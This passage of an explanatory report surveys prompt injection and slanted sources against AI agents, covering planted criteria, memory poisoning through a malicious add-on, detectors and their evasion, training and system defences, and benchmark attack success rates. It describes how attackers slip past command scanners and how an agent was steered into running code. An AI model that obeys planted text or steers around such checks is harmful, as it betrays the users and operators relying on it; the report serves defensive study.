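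The most recent results come from Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, who separated recognising a good source from relying on it. In their scenarios, two sources contradict each other. One was right in 7 of 8 earlier reports and the other in 4 of 8. Zhang and colleagues asked each model which source had the better record. In a separate request, they asked which claim it supported, then swapped the records and asked again:

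$$\Delta_{\text{hist}} = \Pr(\hat{Y} = B \mid LH) - \Pr(\hat{Y} = B \mid HL)$$

*B* is the second source's claim. *LH* means the second source has the better record, and *HL* means the first does. A model that always chooses the claim from the source with the better record scores 100 percentage points, and one that ignores the records scores 0. The table also shows how much the choice shifted when only the order of the text changed.

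| Model | Identified the better record | Effect of swapping records (points) | Size of text-order effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.2 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 1.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 13.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 | 43.7 |

When nothing else separates the claims, the best choice is to back the source with the better record, so a careful reader would score close to 100, although Zhang and colleagues didn't treat either choice as correct. Qwen3.5-27B nearly always identified the better source, yet the order of the text had about 60 times as much effect on its choice as the sources' records did. Restating the facts before the question raised its score from 1 point to 25.6, and adding a rule for weighing evidence to an organised version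 of the facts raised it to 64.4, which shows that the model could use the information.

Repetition had little effect in this study. Qwen3.5-27B's choice moved by 2 points when one report was repeated, by 5.7 when a second person passed that report on, and by 58.7 when a separate observation was added. This seems to conflict with Schuster and colleagues' result, but Zhang and colleagues' scenarios stated where each report came from. Web pages often don't, so a model may be unable to tell five independent reviews from five copies of one.

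Models may also be slow to lose confidence. In *From Evidence to Belief* (2025), evidence for the right answer made models highly confident, but conflicting evidence had no statistically significant effect on their confidence.

### Classifiers that look for instructions

Many prompt-injection filters are classifiers that scan incoming text for instructions. Seo and colleagues ran two filters on the 7,000 slanted comments from their social media study. For comparison, they made a second set by adding to each comment an instruction telling the agent to record the comment's topic and stance.

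| Filter | Comments with an order flagged | Comments without an order flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Language model looking for malicious instructions | 7,000 of 7,000 | 7 of 7,000 |
| Perplexity filter | 0 of 7,000 | 0 of 7,000 |

A perplexity filter flags text to which a language model assigns low probability. It can catch garbled strings, but all these comments were fluent. The language model flagged every comment that contained an order and only seven that didn't, all on sensitive subjects such as the death penalty.

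The attackers didn't need to put commands in the comments because their add-on decided what the agent saved. Eight scanners for malicious add-ons each passed it in all 20 runs, and the automated audit of OpenClaw's official registry passed it too. When Seo and colleagues changed the add-on to save the comments as commands, two of the eight scanners flagged it every time and the registry's audit recommended a review. An attacker who knows that a scanner looks for commands can therefore get past it by storing the same opinions as ordinary observations.

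Seo and colleagues then built a filter that uses GPT-4.1 to check each record the agent saves to memory for bias that could influence the user's decisions.

| Subject of the planted record | Detected |
|---|---|
| Political candidates | 98.4% |
| Celebrity rumours | 91.4% |
| Brands | 69.3% |
| Policy issues | 63.0% |
| Overall | 82.1% |

Seo and colleagues measured a false alarm rate of 5.6%, but they used 1,000 neutral comments, which a filter for slant should let through easily. A real feed is full of sincere, one-sided opinions, and a filter that checks only for slant would probably flag many of them, including the campaign group's article. A false alarm does little harm here, though, because it only keeps the record out of memory and the user can still read the original.

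### Detectors of goal change and shifted attention

Other detectors compare what a model is doing with what its user asked. They can catch hijacked actions but miss planted criteria, which leave the task unchanged. Slanted selection is even harder to detect, because the page may contain no false rule and the model's actions don't reveal that the suction figures are missing.

A language model's attention may reveal more about whether a framing was injected. When the model computes its next token, it gives each earlier token a weight, and the Focus Score estimates how much of that weight falls on the trusted instruction. Liu and colleagues found that the score was lower under the Criteria Attack than on clean inputs in all three of their tasks, though it dropped less than under goal hijacking.

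This is promising for planted criteria, but the clean inputs contained no added text. An honest passage of the same length might also draw attention away from the instruction, and an assistant should attend closely to a detailed review. A fair test would compare the Criteria Attack with honest, useful guidance on recognising spam. Liu and colleagues also tested short texts with explicit rules, so their result doesn't show whether attention would shift for a page that merely presents evidence selectively.

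### Looking for slant across the results

Selection is easier to see in a group of passages than in any one of them. Wu and Saxena's filter, BiasDef, exploits the fact that an attacker's passages need to be both highly relevant, so that the model retrieves them, and strongly one-sided. It works in four steps:

1. The software retrieves more passages than the model will need and measures each one's similarity to the question.
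2. It also calculates each passage's polarization score, which estimates the side it takes. In a check on 350 passages, these scores closely matched GPT-5.2's ratings of stance (rank correlation 0.91).
3. It looks for the similarity cut-off at which the stances above and below differ most.
4. It discards everything above the cut-off and gives the model the most relevant of the remaining passages.

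For the third step, BiasDef uses KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ:

$$\hat{t} = \arg\max_t \; \text{KL}\big(q_L(\cdot\,;t)\,\|\,q_R(\cdot\,;t)\big)$$

Here *t* is a possible cut-off, and *q* with the subscript *L* or *R* is the distribution of stances below or above it.

In the main tests, BiasDef reduced the shift in the model's answers to about a sixth of its size without the defense. It removed every planted passage from the top five results for over 70% of questions. But when the attacker added five or ten passages, planted passages still made up 19% or 20% of the results on average. The failures must therefore be concentrated in a minority of questions, where planted text could still dominate.

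When there was no attack, the filter also reduced the share of relevant genuine pages in the top five from 64% to 56%. This is probably because BiasDef always chooses some cut-off and discards the most relevant passages. It would also discard the campaign group's article if that article were unusually relevant and one-sided.

Wu and Saxena argue that an attacker who knows about BiasDef faces a dilemma, because milder passages are harder to detect but also shift the answer less. They think escaping it would require precise knowledge of the genuine passages, which they assume the attacker lacks. That assumption is reasonable for a private collection but weaker for the open web, or for the Wikipedia pages in their main test, which anyone can read.

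### Comparing activations before and after reading

Someone with access to a model's activations can compare them before and after the model reads a page. This could show whether the model has moved away from the assistant's usual character, or whether it is treating outside text as the user's words, which the role probes described earlier measure. The comparison might help detect a planted self-description or a disguised order.

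Changed conclusions are harder to assess, because good evidence also changes a model's activations. A detector would have to separate good reasons for the change from bad ones, and the model may not represent that difference. Pradhan and Goley trained probes on two open models to distinguish valid from impossible statistics. The probes separated the two well across subjects when the models read a single source, with average scores of 0.87 and 0.88 (0.5 is chance), but the scores fell to 0.52 and 0.56 when the models weighed four sources.

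With four sources, probes for whether a source's method sounded legitimate still worked across subjects (0.83 and 0.92). An auditor could therefore use activations to tell whether a model represented a source as credible, but not whether the source was in fact credible.

### Removing passages and tracing sources

An operator who can't inspect the model's activations can test a suspect passage by removing it and running the task again. If the assistant recommends one vacuum cleaner with the buyer's guide and another without it, the guide changed the recommendation. This comparison works for planted criteria and slanted facts as well as for orders, because it measures the passage's effect on the answer. Since answers also vary by chance, the operator needs to run each version several times.

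A passage that changes the recommendation may still be honest evidence. Removing the report of battery fires would also change the recommendation, and the assistant was right to rely on that report. The method can therefore only identify passages that deserve a closer look.

Removing one passage at a time can also miss an attack that uses several passages. If five articles from one manufacturer fill the search results, removing any one leaves four with the same framing. An operator could remove groups of passages instead, but ten passages can form 1,023 groups. Removing everything from one publisher at a time takes fewer tests, provided the operator knows who published each passage.

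Source tracing links each claim in an answer to a passage, and each passage to its author and original evidence. A trace could reveal that five articles rest on one company's measurements, or that a definition of spam came from the email being examined. But it can't reveal what is missing, so an answer that accurately cites five articles about noise would look well supported, and only a further search for other criteria would find the suction figures.

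A record of where something came from may not be enough. In Seo and colleagues' attack, the saved notes described the planted comments as opinions seen on a social network, and the models' later answers still matched those opinions over 90% of the time.

### Asking the model itself

The simplest check is to ask the model whether a source is trustworthy or has influenced it. But models often miss concepts injected into their activations, even when told to expect them, so their reports about what influenced them should be checked against other evidence.

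Models can judge a source well when that is their only task. When Pradhan and Goley showed six models only the source with the impossible margin of error and asked for a statistical review, the models identified the exact flaw in 95% to 100% of cases. But they identified an impossible significance value in a marketing example in only 0% to 23% of cases. They also criticised every valid claim they reviewed, so a system that flagged every source the models criticised would have flagged all the honest ones.

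The models used this ability much less when they had to weigh several sources. In the margin-of-error case, the three Claude models questioned the figure in 15% to 29% of their reasoning traces. When they questioned it, they still endorsed the source 48% to 77% of the time.

Pradhan and Goley also gave the models a checklist that named the exact statistical checks to make. This is a best case, because a real defender wouldn't know in advance which flaw to look for. The table shows how far the source moved the estimate, calculated from the baselines and changes that Pradhan and Goley report.

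| Model | Impossible statistics | Impossible, with checklist | Valid statistics | Valid, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.81 |

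The paper concludes that the checklist caused blanket scepticism, since every model that gave less weight to impossible statistics also gave less weight to valid ones. Its figures support a milder conclusion, because the gap between valid and impossible statistics widened in all six models, and GPT-5.4 gave valid ones almost as much weight as it did without the checklist. But the checklist led two models to give impossible statistics more weight, so the same prompt can help one model and harm another.

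Asking a model in general terms which types of source it trusts is also unreliable. Schuster and colleagues compared their models' stated preferences between types of source with the preferences the models showed when facts conflicted. The two were opposite in 38 of 195 comparisons.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose an assistant reads 10,000 documents, 10 of which are poisoned, and the detector catches 95% of the poisoned documents but wrongly flags 2% of the honest ones.

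| Documents | Number | Expected alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 10 | 9.5 |
| Honest | 9,990 | 199.8 |
| Total | 10,000 | 209.3 |

Only 9.5 of about 209 alerts are real, or 4.5%. The general formula is:

$$P(\text{poisoned} \mid \text{alert}) = \frac{p\,d}{p\,d + (1-p)\,f}$$

Here *p* is the share of documents that are poisoned, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false alarm rate. Raising the detection rate to 100% would barely help, since it would add only half a real alert. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would make about half the alerts real.

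At the rates Seo and colleagues measured for their memory filter, the same 10,000 documents would produce about 8 real alerts and 559 false ones. The share of alerts that are real is higher where attacks are common. If a tenth of the pages about a heavily marketed product were poisoned, 84% of the illustrative detector's alerts would be real.

A second detector with the same error rates could recheck the 209 alerts. If its mistakes were independent of the first detector's, it would leave about 9 real alerts and 4 false ones. Their mistakes probably wouldn't be independent, though, because an honest but strongly partisan article could easily set off both detectors.

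## What makes a model resist injected framings, and how well does it work?

A model can be defended against planted text through training that teaches it which sources may give it instructions, system design that restricts what it can do after reading untrusted text, and careful handling of sources, which limits how far one slanted page can move its answer. Training and system design have made hijacked actions much rarer. By July 2026, the most resistant model on a leading benchmark followed planted instructions in 0.2% of single attempts. Only careful handling of sources deals directly with slanted sources like the lopsided buyer's guide, and developers publish far fewer results for it.

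### Training models to rank their sources

In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained models on conversations containing instructions from low-ranking sources. The models learned to follow such an instruction if it fit what the higher-ranking sources wanted, and to answer as though they had never seen it if it conflicted. The researchers treated every instruction in a web page or other tool output as a conflict. After such training, the shopping assistant should compare the vacuum cleaners as if the hidden line about forwarding an email address weren't on the page.

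StruQ (Chen and colleagues, 2024) comes close to the two-slot prompt that Willison had hoped for. The application puts the trusted instruction and the outside data in separate slots, marked with reserved tokens, and a filter deletes those tokens from the data so that a web page can't fake the boundary. The researchers train the model on examples in which the data slot sometimes contains an order and the correct answer ignores it. Unlike a parameterised query, this separation depends on what the model has learned, so it doesn't guarantee that the model will ignore an injected order.

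SecAlign, a later method from the same group and researchers at Meta, also shows the model what a wrong answer looks like. Each training case has an input *x* containing a planted order, a good answer *y⁺* that does the user's task, and a bad answer *y⁻* that obeys the planted order. Training minimises a standard loss for learning from such pairs:

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

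Here *π* with the subscript *θ* is the probability the model now assigns to an answer, and *π* with the subscript "ref" is the probability it assigned before this training. The constant *β* sets the weight of the comparison, and *σ* maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the good answer becomes more probable relative to the bad one.

The formula also helps explain why planted criteria still flipped many conclusions when Liu and colleagues tested models trained with StruQ and SecAlign. In the training data, the bad answer follows an order to do something else. The noise-first guide gives a false criterion but no such order, and the training data has no bad answers that apply a false criterion. A developer could add pairs with such answers, but would also need pairs in which the outside text supplies a sound criterion and the good answer uses it.

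Later versions of these methods have the same aim. Meta SecAlign (2025) applied the training to larger models with published weights and gave untrusted data its own role in the chat format. In its 2026 work on the instruction hierarchy, OpenAI trained models on tasks where instructions from different sources conflict and a short program can grade the response. It designed the tasks so that a model can't score well just by refusing.

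Anthropic's constitution states a similar rule. Claude should treat instructions in a document as information, not as commands it must obey, so it should take them into account rather than ignore them. A hidden line that tells AI readers to recommend one machine is good evidence that the guide containing it is unreliable, and a model trained to answer as though the line weren't there would not use that evidence. Under the constitution's rule, Claude can tell the shopper what it found and give the guide less weight.

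### Keeping untrusted text away from actions

A system can also prevent harm even when the model is fooled. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) describes two such safeguards. Probes inspect each tool result before the model acts on it and flag anything that looks like an injected instruction. In a setting called auto mode, a classifier also blocks tool calls that look dangerous, so an attack has to get past both.

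Probes and classifiers can make mistakes, so some designs rely on fixed rules instead. Willison suggested in 2023 splitting the work between two models. One has access to tools but never sees untrusted text, and the other reads the text but can't act. Microsoft has built a system called FIDES, which PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes as using information flow control to prevent indirect prompt injection deterministically. Information flow control is an older idea from computer security, and in an agent it works roughly like this:

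1. The software labels each input as trusted or untrusted, and as public or confidential.
2. Anything the model produces from an untrusted input also counts as untrusted.
3. Before each action, ordinary code compares the labels with a written policy.
4. If the policy forbids the action, the code blocks it or asks the user.

After the shopping assistant opens the buyer's guide, everything the assistant writes counts as untrusted. A policy that forbids using untrusted text to set an email's recipient would block the message to the manufacturer, no matter how strongly the hidden line had influenced the model.

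This protection makes an agent less useful, because some useful tasks require it to act on what it reads. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL, which combines the two-model split with information flow control. CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks in a standard agent benchmark with its security guarantee in force, compared with 84% for an undefended system.

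The guarantee doesn't cover the assistant's conclusions. Its recommendation is also untrusted text, but the application has to show it to the shopper, who asked for it. If the assistant is allowed to buy the machine, the policy can require the shopper to confirm the purchase, but the shopper would be relying on the same lopsided comparison.

### Labelling, discounting and balancing sources

Applications can mark outside text more heavily than with a single role label. PYMNTS reports that Microsoft does this with a technique called spotlighting. One version inserts a special character between all the words of a document, so that every part is marked as outside text. This should help with role confusion, since the model has a repeated signal of the text's source to weigh against its style. But marking the buyer's guide as outside text would not supply the information it leaves out.

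To discount a source correctly, a reader needs to know whether its reports are independent. Probability theory gives a rule for combining them:

$$\frac{P(H \mid e_1,\dots,e_n)}{P(\neg H \mid e_1,\dots,e_n)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)} \times \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(e_i \mid H)}{P(e_i \mid \neg H)}$$

*H* is a claim, such as that the first vacuum cleaner is better, and each *e* is a report. The product on the right is valid only if the reports are independent once we know whether *H* is true. Suppose the odds of *H* start at 1 to 1, and a favourable review is twice as likely if *H* is true. Five independent favourable reviews raise the odds to 32 to 1, a probability of about 97%. If the manufacturer wrote all five and would have written them whether or not *H* was true, the odds stay at 1 to 1.

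A model can apply the rule only if it has information about who wrote the reviews, and web pages often hide this. An application would supply that information if it grouped passages by publisher before passing them to the model.

Another method has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers. Xiang and colleagues proposed this in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) and proved, for some kinds of question, a limit on the damage a few corrupted passages can do. If the answers are combined by vote, one planted passage in ten contributes only one vote. But if the other nine don't address the question, they contribute none, and the planted passage's vote is the only one. This may often happen with narrow claims like the ones Zhan and colleagues tested. Voting also works better for short factual answers than for a comparison of two machines.

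Balancing the search results restores information that a slanted selection leaves out. The assistant could list the criteria that matter for vacuum cleaners before it opens any page, then search for each one. The manufacturer's five articles would fill the results for noise but not for suction. Retrieving more varied passages is a weaker form of balancing, and it didn't prevent the shift in Wu and Saxena's tests.

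When the evidence is too limited, the model can abstain. An assistant that found figures only for noise could report that it can't yet tell which machine is better. Abstaining prevents a false conclusion but gives an attacker an easier goal, since a competitor who can't get its own machine recommended might settle for making the assistant unsure about the better one.

### Scores on the Gray Swan benchmark

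The most detailed public scores are for planted orders. Gray Swan, a security company, built its Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark with Anthropic, other developers and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes. Competition participants looked for attacks in 28 scenarios involving coding, computer use and other tools. An attack succeeds only if it makes the model take an irreversible harmful action, such as leaking private data, deleting files or sending money. The testers kept 1,130 entries that worked well across several models.

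| Model | Success within 1 attempt | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | – | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | – | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | – | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | – | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | – | 43.9% |

Anthropic published these results about its own models and its competitors', which is a reason for some caution. But it tested the Claude models without extra safeguards and the others through public services that may include some, so this difference probably didn't favour Claude.

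OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5.6 show a similar weakness. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that the model had a low failure rate against attacks typed directly into a chat and a higher one against attacks that arrived through tools and external content.

Less than a year earlier, on an older Gray Swan benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on a single attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. That benchmark used different attacks, so the fall from 4.7% to 0.2% doesn't measure progress. The two Opus models in the table faced the same attacks, and the success rate within 15 attempts fell by almost two-thirds from one version to the next.

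Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, mostly continues this trend. Anthropic's system card reports that it did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection evaluation Anthropic published. On the Gray Swan benchmark, it tied with another Claude model, Fable 5.1, for the lowest attack success rate of any model tested, according to Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026). But Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in text that users paste into their own messages, according to the system card as quoted by Digital Matters, which found no figure for how much more likely.

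The exception is consistent with role confusion, since pasted text lacks even the tool label that a fetched page has. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* therefore advises developers to mark pasted text. It suggests tags that include a random identifier (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Prompting Guidance For Claude Opus 5.5*) and describes them as only one layer of protection. An outsider can't guess the identifier in advance, so they can't write a convincing closing tag to make the rest of a document look like the user's words.

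Smaller models are catching up with larger ones at resisting injected commands. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026), Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheap model released in October 2026, resisted adaptive attackers in coding and computer use about as well as Anthropic's larger models. It did worse than Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 on the Gray Swan benchmark, mostly in tasks where it operates a computer through its graphical interface.

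### What happens when the attacker tries again

If each attempt had the same chance *p* of success and didn't depend on the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be:

$$P_k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

With *k* = 15, the predicted rate is about 3% for Opus 5 (*p* = 0.002) and about 38% for GPT-5.6 Sol (*p* = 0.031). The measured rates were 2.0% and 20.0%. The gap for Opus 5 is too small to mean much, because its *p* is rounded and a true value of 0.0015 would give 2.2%. Rounding can't explain the gap for GPT-5.6 Sol.

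The lower measured figures suggest that successes cluster, with some scenarios or attacks producing repeated successes and others almost none. Suppose a model is tested on 100 scenarios, and no attempts succeed in 90 of them while 31% succeed in each of the other ten. Its average rate is 3.1%, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's. Fifteen attempts per scenario would produce a success in nearly all of the weak ten and none of the rest, so the rate within 15 attempts would be about 10%, instead of the 38% expected if every attempt had the same chance of success. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate within 15 attempts is 20%, which is between these two figures.

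Older results show the same pattern over more attempts. If attempts against Opus 4.5 had been independent, at least one would have succeeded 38% of the time within ten attempts and 99% of the time within 100, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. According to VentureBeat, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface without safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. If those attempts had been independent, the second figure would have been almost exactly 100%.

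Successful attacks cluster in a few scenarios, so a defender who has tested those scenarios could prevent most of the successes with a few fixes. The clustering also helps an attacker who knows which scenarios are vulnerable. An average over 28 scenarios is a poor guide to the risk in the one a particular company depends on.

An attacker doesn't need to try the same user 15 times either, because, as Anthropic points out, one page can compromise any agent that reads it. If a million agents opened a page as effective as the average benchmark attack, a 0.2% success rate would mean about 2,000 hijacked agents. Most malicious pages are probably weaker than attacks selected for a benchmark, but reaching each additional agent costs the attacker almost nothing.

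### Attackers who adapt to the defence

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Their human attackers also often beat models with near-perfect benchmark scores.

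Anthropic therefore also tested Opus 5 against attackers who refine their attempts. It used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan, for coding and computer use, and attacks written by professional testers for web browsing. The table shows the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded when the models reasoned before acting.

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8, no safeguards | Opus 5, no safeguards | Opus 5, with safeguards |
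|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 23 of 40 | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 7 of 14 | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Web browsing | 10 | 81 of 129 | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

The safeguards were probes in the first two settings and auto mode in the third. The zero for browsing therefore describes the model with its safeguards, and the model alone failed in 11 environments. Even with zero successes in 129 environments, the true share of vulnerable ones could be as high as 2.3% if those tested were a random sample. Anthropic chose environments with high-quality attacks that the model was certain to see, which makes them harder than ordinary browsing, but attackers will also think of things that the testers didn't.

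Two settings can have nearly the same success rate per attempt but differ widely in how many scenarios an attacker can break. In coding, only 0.56% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded without safeguards, but at least one attempt succeeded in a third of the scenarios. In computer use, the rate was 0.54%, and every success came from a single scenario, in which about 15 of 200 attempts must have worked. A company whose task resembled that scenario would face a success rate of about 7.5%.

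These tests give the attacker some advantages, since real attackers don't usually know the exact task, and they risk detection if they keep trying. However, Anthropic optimised the coding attacker against earlier models before using it on Opus 5, so the result shows how well old attacks transfer. An attacker trained on Opus 5 itself might do better.

In August 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported a targeted attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running Opus 5 in auto mode. When asked to summarise a web page, the agent ran the attacker's code in up to 80% of Rehberger's attempts, according to *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic told Rehberger that the agent was working as designed.

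Rehberger's result is compatible with the browser score, because he attacked a different product with one carefully prepared page. But it shows a way around these defences that doesn't depend on a planted order. He relied on the agent to refuse an obviously unsafe step and then choose a workaround he had anticipated. A probe that looks for injected instructions may find little to flag in such a page, because the agent generates the harmful step itself. The attack resembles an injected framing in that respect, although it ended in an action.

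### The missing scores for conclusions and self-descriptions

All the scores above count only hijacked actions. If the lopsided buyer's guide changed the assistant's recommendation in all 129 browser environments, the attack success rate would still be zero.

A model can resist most planted orders and still adopt opinions planted in its memory, so its resistance to orders may not predict its resistance to slant. On the Gray Swan benchmark, GPT-5.5 carried out planted orders within 15 attempts 20.8% of the time. In Seo and colleagues' study, 91% of its answers matched a slant that an attacker had stored in its memory. The second attack required a malicious add-on, so the two figures aren't comparable as measures of risk.

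Even benchmarks with suitable tasks do not test whether an attacker can change a model's conclusions. *FrontierBreach*, from PromptArmor, a company that sells AI security, uses long business tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. An attacker could profit from changing that recommendation, but the objectives PromptArmor lists are data theft, ransomware and unauthorised changes to systems.

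The closest 2026 measurements of changed conclusions come from the academic studies described earlier. The most direct is Zhan and colleagues' test with planted passages, in which the best of five recent models reached a wrong verdict in about a quarter of the cases it judged. No developer has published a comparable score for a model as recent as Opus 5. Developers do test how suggestible models are when describing themselves, but almost always with an interviewer in the user's role rather than a planted document.

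Other findings in the Opus 5 card bear indirectly on whether injected framings can change the model's conclusions. When users pressed the model on something it knew to be incorrect, it agreed with them more often than Sonnet 5 and Mythos Preview did, but less often than other recent models. An earlier Claude model that reviewed a draft of the card's alignment section also pointed to internal reports that Opus 5 can pass on claims from other AI agents without checking them. If a helper agent summarized a slanted page, an agent that repeated the summary would pass on the slant.

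### Can the problem be solved?

After Anthropic published the browser results, The Decoder ran the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. According to the same article, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. David C reached a similar view based on the architecture of language models.

Part of this disagreement is about what "solved" means. A shopper using an agent to help with a purchase may accept an attack that succeeds once in a thousand tries, as they accept the risk of ordinary fraud. A bank whose agent can move money needs more than a low average success rate, because attackers will look for the exceptions. Results from adaptive attacks support the pessimists by the bank's standard. Twelve defences looked strong until someone designed attacks specifically for them, and about a month after the release of Opus 5, one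 researcher found a page that worked against it most of the time.

The pessimists' argument applies to the model more than to the system around it. Ordinary code can guarantee that no email leaves the application after the assistant has read an untrusted page, regardless of how the page affected the model. Such a policy prevents hijacking of the actions it covers, but it also blocks legitimate tasks that need those actions. So hijacked actions look like a manageable engineering problem where people are willing to give up those tasks.

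An equivalent guarantee seems impossible for a model's conclusions, because a rule that kept out the buyer's guide would also keep out the report of a battery fire. Defences can make a slanted page less influential and easier to notice, but a model that uses information from strangers will sometimes reach wrong conclusions, as people do.

### Resisting too much

A model can also become too resistant to persuasion. For example, an assistant whose training data predate a vacuum cleaner's recall might believe the product is safe and dismiss the recall notice as attempted manipulation, leaving the shopper worse off than a more easily persuaded assistant would.

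The attack success rate for changed conclusions can't detect this failure, because it covers only answers that were right to begin with. The effect on overall accuracy depends on two rates:

$$A' = A(1-m) + (1-A)\,c$$

*A* is the share of answers that are right at the start and *A′* the share after someone has challenged every answer. The model gives up a right answer with probability *m* and corrects a wrong one with probability *c*. Take three models that each start with 60% of their answers right:

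| Model | Right answers abandoned (*m*) | Wrong answers corrected (*c*) | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes its mind | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Stubborn | 10% | 20% | 62% |
| Open | 30% | 90% | 78% |

By attack success rate alone, the first model is perfect and the third is the worst. That ranking would be sensible if nearly all challenges came from attackers trying to overturn right answers, but it is misleading when good and bad challenges are equally common.

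In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024), Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal trained models both to resist and to accept persuasion. They had models argue about questions with known answers and recorded how the arguments branched. Like SecAlign, they used preference pairs. Theirs came from these dialogues and favoured accepting an argument when it led to the right answer and resisting it when it led to a wrong one. Models trained only to resist became worse at accepting good corrections, and models trained only to accept became easier to mislead. Training on both gave the best overall results when the test contained both kinds of persuasion.

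The balanced training also helped in debates between a strong and a weak model. The stronger model more consistently raised the weaker one's performance, whereas without the training, the pair's final answer often depended on which model spoke first.

Sceptical prompts, like one-sided training, can make a model distrust sound evidence, as Pradhan and Goley's checklist did with valid statistics. A test of resistance would reveal this problem if it included sound evidence as well as bad.

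Balanced training still requires a way to tell good persuasion from bad. Trainers can check trivia answers against an answer key, but they have none for the shopper's comparison.
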